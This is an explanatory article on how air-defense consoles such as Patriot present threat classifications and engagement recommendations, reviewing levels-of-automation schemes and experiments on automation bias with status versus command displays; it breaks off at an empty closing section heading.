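# How Air-Defense Consoles Present Threat Classifications and Engagement Recommendations

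## How a console turns a radar track into a proposed engagement

Ground-based air-defense systems use radar to find aircraft and missiles, and shoot down those that threaten a defended place. In the old gun batteries, people did nearly all the judging. In the Patriot missile system, which the US Army fielded in the early 1980s, a computer works out what kind of object the radar has found, how dangerous it is and which missile to fire at it. The crew sees the result on a console as symbols, words and prompts, and accepts or overrules it, often within seconds. The result may be a bare label, a percentage, a ranked list, an order or a countdown. Researchers have studied how people and computers should share these judgments since at least the 1980s, and the question became urgent after Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in 2003.

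Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, trace how the operator's job changed. Gun crews put up a "curtain of steel" and fired at whatever came near. Missiles cost too much for that, so the aim became to have the best-placed unit fire one missile, or at most two, at each attacker. The AN/TSQ-73 Missile Minder, a command computer, recommended which units should take which threats, and Patriot then moved some of that logic into the weapon itself. The operator's remaining work is supervisory control, which means setting up the machine, watching it and stepping in. Hawley and colleagues warn that operators can lose their grasp of the situation and that their skills can decay as a result of this change.

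### One track, from detection to launch

The US Army field-manual chapter *Patriot Air Defense System* describes how a battery's radar and computer divide the work. The radar searches for, detects, classifies, identifies and tracks targets. The weapons control computer, located in the crew's cabin (the engagement control station), processes the track data and sends the launch order.

When an object comes into range, the radar picks up repeated echoes from it, and the computer opens a track, a running record of the object's position, speed, course and history. The operator's map shows the object as a symbol, usually with a short line for heading and speed, but doesn't show the echoes themselves.

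The computer classifies the track by comparing its speed, height and flight path with stored profiles to estimate what kind of object it is. A tactical ballistic missile (TBM), a short-range missile, falls fast along a mostly unpowered arc. An anti-radiation missile (ARM) homes on radar emissions, so it heads for the battery's own radar. Aircraft fly flatter and slower, and they turn. The operator sees the classification as a change in the track's symbol or a few letters beside it.

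Identification is a separate judgment of whether the object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown. One input is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. An aircraft that doesn't answer isn't necessarily hostile, because a transponder can fail or be off, so the computer also weighs other cues, such as whether the aircraft keeps to an agreed route. *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems* (Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick, 1985) describes a simulation in which subjects sorted approaching aircraft into friends and hostiles using five cues, none of which was conclusive and which could conflict. The console usually shows only the resulting identification, as a color or a symbol shape.

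The two judgments also depend on each other. Nobody expects a friendly ballistic missile to be falling on the battery, so an aircraft that the computer wrongly classifies as one is likely to be judged "hostile" too.

Next the computer ranks the tracks by the danger they pose and matches weapons to them, a step engineers call threat evaluation and weapon assignment. It projects each object's path, estimates what the object could hit and how soon, and works out which launchers could intercept it in time. The operator sees the ranking and, on some systems, a proposed pairing of target and weapon.

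According to the field manual, the battery may engage a track once the track counts as hostile and the computer has sent a launch command to the selected launcher. Everything that matters for the question of acceptance happens before that command. After launch, the radar picks up the missile and opens a two-way data link with it. The computer steers the missile near the target, where the missile's own seeker takes over the search while the radar illuminates the target. Most Patriot missiles explode close to the target, but the newer PAC-3 type strikes it directly.

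### The two consoles

A Patriot control station has a crew of three, according to *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019). The tactical control officer and tactical control assistant work the system directly, and the third crew member runs communications. The battalion's coordination center, which oversees several batteries, also has two consoles, with a panel between them that shows the state of every battery. The senior operator there talks to brigade headquarters about identification on one voice circuit, and the assistant talks about engagements on another.

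Air-defense consoles look much alike from one system to the next. The main screen shows a map, with a symbol for each track. The operator can show or hide whole categories of symbols to reduce clutter. To learn more about a track, the operator "hooks" it by moving a cursor onto it and pressing a button. A panel then lists details such as the track's height, speed and IFF response. The console alerts the operator with lights, tones or lines of text. The operator uses a separate set of controls to approve, hold or cancel an engagement.

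This layout makes a track's label easier to see than the numbers that might contradict it. The label is always on the map, for every track. To see the numbers, the operator has to hook the track and look at another part of the screen, which takes a few seconds and shows only one track at a time. This hardly matters with three tracks on the map, but with forty it may determine whether anyone checks the numbers.

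### The ten levels of automation

Engineers usually describe how much a machine does with a ten-step scale from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). The report reviewed ways for people and computers to share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles. The table below gives the scale in its usual condensed form, with an air-defense interpretation added.

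| Level | What the computer does | On an air-defense console |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The operator works from the radar picture alone |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | Every track, and every launcher that can reach it |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | A short list of the most dangerous tracks |
| 4 | Suggests one option | One track marked as the next to engage |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the operator approves | A launch that waits for a button press |
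| 6 | Carries it out unless the operator vetoes it in a limited time | A launch at the end of a countdown |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | Notice of a launch that has already happened |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator on request | A launch record that the operator can call up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator if its program so determines | A launch record that may or may not appear |
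| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the operator | No part for the operator |

Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, treat levels 2 to 6 as the range in which people and automation interact. These levels differ largely in what the computer presents to the operator. A computer that can rank forty tracks can show all forty, the top three or only the top one, and the calculation need not change. Levels 5 and 6 can even show the same recommendation, but an operator who does nothing stops the launch at level 5, which engineers call management by consent, and permits it at level 6, management by exception. Patriot's semi-automatic mode works by consent and its automatic mode by exception, and Cummings and colleagues put the time for a veto at about 15 seconds. Hawley and colleagues describe switching from semi-automatic to automatic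 as "trading" control to the computer, as opposed to sharing it.

Cummings and colleagues also compare two levels of automation for the task of allocating missiles to missions. One display listed the missiles' capabilities and the missions' requirements in detail and did a little filtering (level 2). The other showed the same information as a graphic and used a search algorithm to narrow the possible solutions (level 3). In preliminary reactions, military users generally agreed that the detailed display required too much work, and felt that the graphic left out too much for them to understand the problem fully. The displays differed in drawing style as well as level, so it is unclear which difference bothered users. Still, the comparison suggests that moving up a level can remove information an operator would need to disagree.

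The scale has drawn a good deal of criticism. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) reports that the original 1978 table ran to three pages, with separate columns for what the human does and what the computer does. Its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Later authors applied it to whole systems and teams, and Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. In the original wording of level 6, the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". The condensed table allows only "a restricted time to veto", which describes fifteen seconds much better.

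Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form an ordered scale. If a computer filters the options and the human cannot otherwise know what they were, the computer may have more power at level 3 than the number implies. This objection is serious in air defense because an operator who sees only the three top-ranked tracks cannot correct a ranking that put the real threat fourth.

Chinnis and colleagues tested a useful arrangement, screening, that the scale barely captures. In this condition, the computer sent people to the aircraft whose cues conflicted most. The experiment compared it with three other conditions: manual, in which people made every identification; override, in which the computer decided and people could reverse its decisions; and automatic, in which the computer decided everything. When there were few aircraft, every condition involving people outperformed the computer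 alone. When there were many, human involvement kept its full benefit only with screening.

The human advantage was partly built in, since the computer used only four of the five cues and people had to learn the fifth for themselves. The subjects were also novices, and the results were reported as preliminary. Still, people had the same fifth cue in both the override and screening conditions, so extra knowledge cannot explain the gap between those conditions at high load. The ten levels cover only how much authority the computer has, so they don't capture where it directs the operator's attention.

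### Four stages, each with its own level

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scheme in 2000 by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analyzing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can then set the level of automation separately for each stage. Johnson and colleagues grant that this addresses some of the problems, but object that it still leaves out how people and machines depend on one another.

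The four stages are useful for air defense because the engagement sequence fits them fairly well. Radar search and tracking are acquisition, classification and identification are analysis, weapon assignment is choice, and launch is action. Threat ranking is harder to place because it falls between analysis and choice.

A battery in semi-automatic mode runs at level 5 at the action stage, since no missile leaves without approval, and a human can reasonably be said to be in control. At the analysis stage, the same battery may run at a much higher level. The computer has already classified the track and labeled it on the map, perhaps without showing any alternative. The operator can still freely decide whether to fire, but has much less say in whether the track is judged to be a ballistic missile. The display can therefore shape the decision well before any prompt to engage appears.

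### When accepting advice is an error

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Drzymala and colleagues define it for Patriot crews as accepting the system's recommendations "without critical thought". It leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following wrong automated advice despite available contrary evidence, as when an operator fires on a track labeled hostile although the data panel shows a valid IFF reply. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when the console shows an attacker as friendly and no operator hooks (selects) the track to check it.

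Drzymala and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators and asked them to rank eight problems by the harm each could do to a mission, with 8 as the worst. Automation bias averaged 3.0, the second-lowest score. An incomplete understanding of how the system works scored highest, at 6.9. Technical specialists worried more about automation bias than the others did. Drzymala and colleagues suspect that knowing the system well makes the risk easier to see, though the groups were too small to test this. The rankings reflect what soldiers fear, which is a poor guide to how often a problem occurs, especially one that is hard to notice in oneself. The top-ranked problem also overlaps with automation bias, because an operator who does not know where the classifier tends to fail has no particular reason to question it.

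If the computer is right on 95 tracks in 100 and the unaided operator on 80, it is sensible for the operator to accept the computer's advice most of the time. The result of an engagement also doesn't show how well the operator checked that advice. An operator may check every available reading, find that all of them support a wrong label, and fire on a friendly aircraft without any bias. Another may approve a correct engagement by luck, without checking anything.

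Experiments on displays therefore need four outcomes, here for advice to engage a track:

| | Operator accepts | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct acceptance: the battery engages an attacker | Wrong rejection: the attacker may get through |
| Advice is wrong | Wrong acceptance: the battery fires on a friendly or harmless aircraft | Correct rejection: the battery holds its fire |

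Accepting a wrong recommendation counts as a commission error only if contrary evidence was available. Omission errors fit the table less well because the console displays no advice, unless the absence of an alert counts as advice that nothing is wrong.

The important measures are how often operators accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. Suppose a console gives 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right. With display A, operators accept 95% of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones, which gives 875 correct decisions and 80 wrong acceptances. With display B, they accept 85% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, which reduces correct decisions to 825 and wrong acceptances to 40.

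Display A has higher overall accuracy. Display B leads to 40 fewer wrong acceptances but 90 more wrong rejections, so it is better if firing on a friend is more than 2.25 times as bad as letting an attacker go. The relative harm of these two errors depends on whether the attacker is a lone aircraft or a missile falling on a city, and on how many friendly aircraft are in the sky.

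## Status displays and command displays compared

Suppose the radar picks up an object 40 kilometers away, falling steeply at 1,200 meters a second, which will arrive in about 33 seconds. The computer classifies it as a tactical ballistic missile. A status display shows "probable ballistic missile" next to the symbol and leaves the operator to decide whether to engage, while a command display shows "engage" next to the symbol.

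An operator who sees "probable ballistic missile" on a status display still has to work out whether it will land on something the battery defends, whether another battery is already handling it, and whether the current rules allow a shot. With a command display, the system has already worked this out, which saves time and spares the operator from recalling the rules under stress. But an operator who works through these questions may also notice that the label is wrong. While tracing where the supposed missile will land, the operator may see that it is following an air corridor, or remember that nobody has reported a launch.

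A command such as "Engage" is also harder to check than a label such as "Ballistic missile." The label describes the object, so the operator can hook the track and compare its speed and height with what a missile's should be. The command doesn't give the computer's reason, so the operator has to guess it before looking for evidence against it. Showing the label and command together gives the operator something to check, but the operator can then act on the command without thinking about the label.

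A status display becomes more like a command display when crews are drilled to respond to each label in only one way. If a crew has standing orders to fire at any ballistic missile headed for a city, the label "probable ballistic missile" on a track headed for a city is practically an order to fire.

### Three experiments in which wrong commands did more harm

William Crocoll and Bruce Coury ran one of the earliest comparisons in 1990, using an aircraft identification task close to air defense. They divided thirty-two people into four groups, which received no aid, status information, a recommendation, or both. The kind of aid made little difference when it was right, but when it was wrong, status information did less harm than a recommendation. With only about eight people per group, the study is better evidence for the direction of this effect than for its size.

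In 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested pilots in a setting where a wrong command could be disastrous. Ice can build up on an airplane's wings or on its tailplane, and the two conditions call for nearly opposite responses. A pilot whose iced wing is stalling should lower the nose and add power. With ice on the tailplane, the nose may drop by itself, and the pilot should pull back and raise the flaps. The experiment's aid was a "smart icing system", a concept developed by Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), including Sarter. The system treats the whole aircraft as an ice sensor and infers the ice from changes in performance and control, so it can be wrong.

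Sarter and Schroeder had 27 pilots each fly 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that named the kind of icing, and nine had a command display that also recommended what to do. The researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

Accurate information from either display helped. Inaccurate information made pilots do worse than those who had no aid at all, and the loss was greater with the command display and in unfamiliar conditions. Pilots followed wrong recommendations even though what they could feel of the aircraft's motion contradicted them, which makes these commission errors in the strict sense. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume a perfectly reliable aid. (A later icing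 experiment tried showing trends in the aid's confidence as a remedy.)

In 2007, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman studied this question in a military command task. Eighteen people had to choose which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. One aid only organized the relevant information, while three others gave increasingly specific advice, up to a single best choice. Correct advice made decisions faster, but wrong advice made them less accurate than decisions made without an aid, most of all when the aid named a single choice.

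Rovira and colleagues also varied how often the aid was right. When it was often wrong, people lost accuracy with both information and advice. When it was usually right, its occasional errors reduced accuracy more with advice than with information. This suggests that people rely more on recommendations that are usually right, so a more reliable aid would give fewer wrong commands, but each would be more likely to be followed.

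### An experiment that found no difference

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students look after a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a part failed, an alarm went off, and the student had to identify the fault and send the right repair order. Fourteen students did this unaided. The others had an aid that named the fault. For 14 students it did nothing more, for 14 it also listed the actions to take, and for 14 it carried out those actions once the student confirmed.

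The aid was right about 18 faults in a row over roughly two hours, then wrong about the next one. Its instructions had warned the students that it wasn't perfect and told them to check each diagnosis.

| Aid | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | Average time to send a correct repair order, while the aid was reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 (42.9%) | 28.3 seconds |
| Diagnosis and recommended actions | 7 of 14 (50%) | 28.5 seconds |
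| Diagnosis, recommendations and execution | 5 of 14 (35.7%) | 20.9 seconds |

The number of students misled differed by one between the status display and the command display. The aid clearly did harm, since 13 of the 14 unaided students diagnosed the same fault correctly. But how much the aid did beyond diagnosing the fault had no detectable effect on how many students it misled. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points, so the result is weak evidence that the two displays are equally safe.

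The students' training could also explain a small difference here. All three aided groups saw the same wrong diagnosis, and the students had spent hours learning which repair goes with which fault. Once they accepted the diagnosis, a list of actions could hardly mislead them further, because training had already made the status display work much like a command. A pilot facing unfamiliar ice has no such routine and has to think about what "tailplane icing" implies.

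The students' mistakes weaken the argument that an extra step catches errors. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading needed to refute it, and those readings contradicted it unambiguously. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading once the numbers stopped fitting the diagnosis. Those who missed it spent the same time per reading as they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students were looking at the numbers without taking them in.

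In a follow-up experiment with 88 students and only the most automated aid, researchers stopped the simulation right after the critical decision and asked the students what they had seen. The answers suggested three ways of making a commission error: leaving the check unfinished, finishing it without noticing the contradiction, and noticing the contradiction but discounting it. A status display mainly helps prevent unfinished checks, and only if the operator treats the label as a prompt to look at the readings. An operator who goes through the readings out of habit can miss the same error with either display.

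The timing results also weaken the case for command displays. Recommending actions did not help students identify the fault faster. The gain of more than seven seconds came only when the aid would also carry out the actions, although its diagnosis was the same. Students in that group spent less time verifying, and on the hardest faults they tended to skip the tests that would have distinguished two similar faults. They were no more likely than the others to accept the one wrong diagnosis, but a single failure per student is a poor test of how much harm skipped checks do over time.

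### One route or all the possible ones

A status display can show more than a label. In *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022) compared an order-like display with one that showed what was possible. Eight pilots at Delft University of Technology flew a simulated helicopter between waypoints, around patches of bad weather, on limited reserve fuel. The baseline display was a map. The advisory display added the shortest safe route with a single turn. The constraint-based display instead shaded all the places where a single turn would be safe, with ellipses to show how much distance each would add, and the pilot picked one.

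One algorithm computed both kinds of help, so both had the same two blind spots. It never considered routes with two turns, even where a gap between two storms made such a route shorter. And it ignored weather that appeared during the flight, although the map showed it. Pilots chose the best route this often:

| Situation | Baseline map | Constraint-based display | Advisory display |
|---|---|---|---|
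| A shorter route with two turns exists | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| New weather appears | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 14 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 6 of 16 |

The difference in the two-turn situation is statistically significant even with eight pilots, but the difference with new weather is not significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The new-weather case is more interesting for air defense because the advice was visibly wrong. The suggested route ran straight through a storm on the pilot's own map. Pilots noticed and didn't fly it, but half of them went around the storm on the side the aid had suggested, which was now the long way. Counting acceptances and rejections would record that these pilots rejected bad advice, but not that the advice still influenced the route they chose. An air-defense operator who declines to fire on a contact labeled "missile" may likewise go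 on treating it as hostile.

On the course without new weather, pilots using the advisory display never overestimated how much of the whole course their fuel would cover, while pilots overestimated it four times with the baseline map and five times with the constraint-based display. But on the leg where new weather appeared, three of seven pilots using the advisory display overestimated their range, compared with one using the constraint-based display and none using the map. This second difference is again only suggestive.

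Pilots preferred the advisory display even in situations where its advice was wrong, and most weren't aware that they had chosen badly. They also found the constraint-based display hard to learn and a lot of work to use. A design team that asked its users which display to build would probably have built the one that led to the worst decisions.

### Does the trade-off hold for skilled crews?

These experiments belong to a larger dispute about what engineers call the lumberjack effect ("the higher the tree, the harder it falls"). *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, summarizes a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that several of them had worked on. With more automation, people performed better and had less workload while the automation worked, but they performed worse and were less aware of the situation when it failed. These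 losses were greatest where automation moved from analyzing a situation to selecting an action, which is also the step from a status display to a command display.

The meta-analysis measured performance after failure mainly by what happened when the aid stopped working and people had to take over by hand. Operators know when an aid has gone blank, but they don't know when a confident "engage" is mistaken. The meta-analysis is therefore less direct evidence on whether operators accept wrong advice than the individual experiments that gave them wrong advice.

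Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected to the evidence. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and in three of those four, more automation either made no difference to routine performance or made it worse, so they see little support there for predictions about complex work. The exception was Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, which used airline pilots in a full simulator. The objection is therefore weaker against the claim about status and command displays than against the lumberjack effect in general, though one experiment with nine pilots per group is still limited evidence.

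Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, then tested the effect with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The crews used a computerized procedure system with varying degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation handled it no worse and scored better on a measure of awareness.

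Wickens and colleagues replied that the valve had failed, not the procedure system. Nobody in the experiment received wrong advice, and an aid that keeps working may well help a crew deal with a broken valve. They also noted that each condition had only eight crews, that the study did not measure routine performance, and that the operators' own ratings did show the expected feeling of being out of the loop.

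The reply is convincing about wrong advice, because an experiment that included no wrong advice can't show that experts resist it. But the reply doesn't supply the missing evidence from skilled crews, and Wickens and colleagues themselves leave open whether the effect carries over to complex real work. The helicopter study adds a little evidence, since its participants were licensed pilots, although some had only about 100 hours of flying.

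### How reliable the aid must be

If a command display is better when the aid is right and worse when it is wrong, the choice depends on how often the aid is right. Let r be that fraction. Suppose that, compared with a status display, a command display raises the operator's accuracy by g when the aid is right and lowers it by l when the aid is wrong. Over many decisions, the command display's advantage in accuracy is

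r × g − (1 − r) × l

The advantage is positive when r × g is larger than (1 − r) × l. Rearranging gives the break-even reliability:

r > l / (l + g)

For example, if the gain is 7 percentage points and the loss is 25 (g = 0.07 and l = 0.25), the break-even reliability is 0.25 / 0.32, or about 0.78. In this case, a command display performs better than a status display if the aid is right more than about 78% of the time.

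This treats every mistake as equally bad. If accepting wrong advice is k times as bad as rejecting right advice, the loss l becomes k × l, and the condition is r > kl / (kl + g). With k = 10, the break-even value of r rises to 2.5 / 2.57, or about 0.97. The table shows the command display's advantage across 1,000 decisions, measured in units of the harm from wrongly rejecting one piece of advice.

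| Reliability of the aid | Both errors cost the same | A wrong acceptance costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | −26 | −701 |
| 80% | +6 | −444 |
| 90% | +38 | −187 |
| 98% | +64 | +19 |

Sarter and Schroeder's condition of perfect reliability is stricter than necessary, but only slightly when the mistake is shooting down a friendly aircraft.

The same arithmetic can compare having an aid with having none, using data from Manzey's first experiment. When the aid was right, aided students identified close to 100% of the faults, against 91% for the unaided group, a gain of 9 points. On the fault that the aid got wrong, 57% of aided students were right, against 93% of unaided ones, a loss of 36 points. The aid therefore had to be right about 80% of the time to break even, and it was right 18 times out of 19, or about 95%. It was worth having if errors are equally serious whether the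 aid is right or wrong. If errors made when the aid is wrong are ten times as serious, break-even rises to about 98% and the aid falls just short.

In that experiment, however, the group using the command display was practically no more accurate than the group using the status display, because both scored close to the maximum. When g is zero, the formula puts break-even at 100% for any loss, however small. In such a task, only speed or a lighter workload could justify the command display.

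### What the formula leaves out

The formula wrongly treats g and l as fixed. In two earlier studies with versions of the life-support task, 21% of people followed a wrong diagnosis in one and 75% did in the other. Rovira's result suggests that l also grows with r, because people trust a reliable aid more. If a designer measures the loss with a mediocre aid and then improves the aid, the break-even point may rise too.

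Reliability also depends on the mix of aircraft and missiles being tracked. Suppose a classifier recognizes 99% of ballistic missiles and mislabels one aircraft in 1,000 as a missile. If 100 of every 10,000 tracks are missiles, it produces 99 correct missile labels and about 10 false ones, so an "engage" recommendation based on the label is right 91% of the time. If only one track in 10,000 is a missile, it produces about one correct label and 10 false ones, and "engage" is right about 9% of the time. The same console could be well above break-even on the first night of a war and far below it a week later, when the enemy has run out of missiles and many friendly aircraft are returning.

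The largest omission is decision time. A correct decision is useless if it comes after the missile has landed, and the main argument for command displays is that they are fast.

To add deadlines to the example, suppose operators with the status display fire on 88% of correctly labeled missiles and 30% of mislabeled aircraft, while operators with the command display fire on 95% and 55%. These figures give the same g of 0.07 and l of 0.25 as before. Suppose also that one in ten status-display decisions comes too late for a shot, while all command-display decisions come in time. Operators with the status display now stop only 79.2% of the missiles, so the command display's gain rises from 7 to 15.8 points. Late decisions also prevent a few mistaken shots, so the command display's loss rises from 25 to 28 points. Break-even drops from 0.78 to 0.64.

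If half the status-display decisions come too late, a command display breaks even when it is right 44% of the time, if all errors count equally. But if shooting down a friendly aircraft is ten times as bad as letting a missile through, the aid has to be right about 89% of the time, even with those late decisions. Time pressure therefore considerably strengthens the case for command displays, but the classifier still has to be reliable when one error is so much worse than the other.

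The number of decisions that come too late depends on the weapon, the warning time and the crew's practice, so a designer has to measure it for each system. In an extreme case, two airliners are on a collision course and the pilots may have well under a minute to act. The designers of the collision-avoidance system TCAS chose commands for this situation.

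## How the wording, source and timing of advice change acceptance

Most of the command displays in these experiments gave people more information than the status displays did. The icing aid's command display, for example, added an instruction to the diagnosis, so its wrong advice could have done more harm because of the extra content or the commanding tone. Framing, strictly defined, means putting the same content in different words, so an experiment can show that framing increases automation bias only if it keeps the content fixed. Tests of who gives the advice and when the operator sees it also need to keep the content fixed.

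### Firm and tentative wording

*Designing Human-AI Systems* (2024) describes a way to vary the wording of an estimate without changing the estimate itself. Some people read that an option has an "80% probability of success" and others that it has a "20% probability of failure". An equivalent test on an air-defense console would show some crews "Engage track 12" and others "Recommend engaging track 12". Nobody seems to have published that comparison with air-defense crews, so the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

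A randomized field experiment, *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026), gave job seekers recommendations worded as direct advice ("You could broaden your job search to other sectors of activity"), as an appeal to what similar job seekers do, or as a warning about biases that can distort a job search. The three wordings had broadly similar effects, and the content of a recommendation mattered much more than its presentation. The wordings don't match perfectly in content, since the behavior of similar people is itself a reason to follow the advice. All three are also much gentler than "Engage", and job seekers have days to consider them.

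*Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a paper on AI advice about health, points to a sharper contrast between "the system marked the patient as x" and "the system thinks you should do x". In 2022, Hammaad Adam and colleagues tested a similar contrast on 438 clinicians and 516 other people, who had to decide whether a mental-health emergency called for medical help or the police. The advice came from an algorithm biased against African-American and Muslim men. Participants chose the police more often for these men when the algorithm recommended it, but when it only flagged a risk of violence, their decisions stayed unbiased, as they were without advice.

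This experiment is probably the best evidence that the form of a recommendation increases automation bias, but it changed more than the tone of the advice. The flag left people to decide whether a risk of violence called for the police, while the recommendation already included that decision. This limitation is greater in the icing experiment and Rovira's targeting experiment, because their recommendations contained an answer that people might not have reached alone. All three experiments support the claim that naming an action makes wrong advice more harmful, but none shows that "Engage" misleads crews more than "Recommend engaging".

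### Wrong prompts beside accurate instruments

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments on automation bias in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, the final report to NASA on this research. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle lined up with their aircraft's symbol, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges went into the red.

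Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding to them. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right. The students could check the aid by glancing at another part of the same screen.

The flights contained 100 events. On six of them the aid gave no advice, and on another six it gave a directive that conflicted with the instruments.

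| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed when the aid was silent | 2.44 of 6 (41%) | 0.18 of 6 (3%) |
| Wrong directives followed | 3.92 of 6 (65%) | No directives to follow |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six wrong directives, and only one student followed none. But the aid gained students about 11 correct responses on the events it handled properly and lost them about 6 on the other 12. It was therefore worth having unless an error on those 12 events was more than about 1.8 times as serious as an error on the rest.

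The students followed the aid over instruments that they knew were always right, even though they guessed, on average, that only 82% of its directives were correct. The actual figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Those who thought the aid was wrong more often followed fewer of its wrong directives, though this could be because students who caught its mistakes had more of them to remember.

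Airline pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alerting system issued a false engine-fire message. Before the flight, the experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire. In another experiment, 75% of crews whose checklist automatically sensed the aircraft's state shut down an engine, compared with 25% of crews using a paper checklist.

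None of these experiments isolates the effect of the recommendation, though people often cite them as evidence about recommendations. Skitka's unaided students had no device to detect events for them, and the paper checklists could not detect events either. Each comparison therefore measures the effect of the whole aid, including its event detection, instructions and wording. A milder aid that displayed "check gauge 2" might have led to just as many missed events.

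### Telling people to check

Skitka's next experiment changed the wording of the aid's directives. It used the same flight task with 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. For half of these crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive. The researchers also varied the training. They told one group that they could check directives against the instruments, and a second group that they must. They told a third group to check every directive too, and also explained omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

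| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Students can verify | 3.84 |
| Students must verify | 3.31 |
| Students must verify, and learn about both kinds of error | 2.59 |

Neither the word "Verify" nor a second crew member had a detectable effect on either kind of error. With 48 crews in each group compared, the experiment could easily have missed a reduction of half an error, but it would probably have detected a large one. The "Verify" prompt appeared with both right and wrong directives, so it didn't show students which ones to check. A crew that sees the same word beside hundreds of correct recommendations will probably stop reading it.

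Only the training about errors made a statistically significant difference. It reduced commission errors by about a third, but students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong directives. None of the training reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same pattern in the crew experiment, published in 2000. Explaining commission errors gives people a reason to distrust a directive they receive, but it doesn't prompt them to check when the aid gives no directive.

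The result for pairs doesn't rule out all help from a second person. The student acting as co-pilot couldn't touch the controls and had to solve multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work. A second operator who is busy on a voice circuit at a control station is in a somewhat similar position. A second person whose only job is to look for evidence against the computer's label might do better, but the experiment didn't include one.

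The evidence for making people answerable for their decisions is also weak. In 1998, Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick tested pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits. Holding some of the pilots accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. But the researchers found this link only afterwards, and it may exist because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more.

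Some pilots in that experiment also falsely remembered seeing cues that would normally have been present. An operator who fires on a friendly aircraft may likewise sincerely recall a supporting reading that the console never showed. Investigators therefore need the recorded data as well as the operator's account to establish what the console showed.

### When the contradiction is impossible to miss

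Skitka then removed the need to check the computer against the gauges. Seventy students imagined being a pilot whose computer reported a fire in engine 1 while the gauges showed engine 2 failing. The experimenters told them how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would shut down, across 18 combinations of reliability and risk. Students mostly followed the more reliable source. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01.

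Skitka concluded that people commit commission errors because they don't look at the other evidence, not because they look at it and discount it. Manzey's later experiment suggests this isn't the whole explanation, since most of the students misled by the diagnosis had opened the readings that refuted it. The scenario stated in words that the gauges and computer disagreed, but an operator at a real screen has to realize that a speed of 250 meters a second doesn't fit the label "ballistic missile".

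The recommended action had a strong effect in two further scenarios. In one, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear plant where either the computer or the gauges indicated the need for an emergency shutdown and the other source showed nothing wrong. They leaned toward the computer when it indicated a shutdown (+0.36) and toward the gauges when they did (−0.38). The preference for acting was much stronger if failing to shut down could release radioactivity.

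In the other scenario, 69 students imagined driving a car that might be overheating and chose whether to stop or drive on. They preferred to stop when the neighborhood was safe, but had no such preference when they would have to get out in a dangerous one. The students faced no time pressure, but their choices suggest that a crew defending a city would accept "engage" more readily than "hold fire" from the same computer, because the harm from a missile getting through is easy to picture. An experiment that compares an order to act with a neutral label may therefore measure a preference for action as well as any effect of the command.

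### Human and machine advisers

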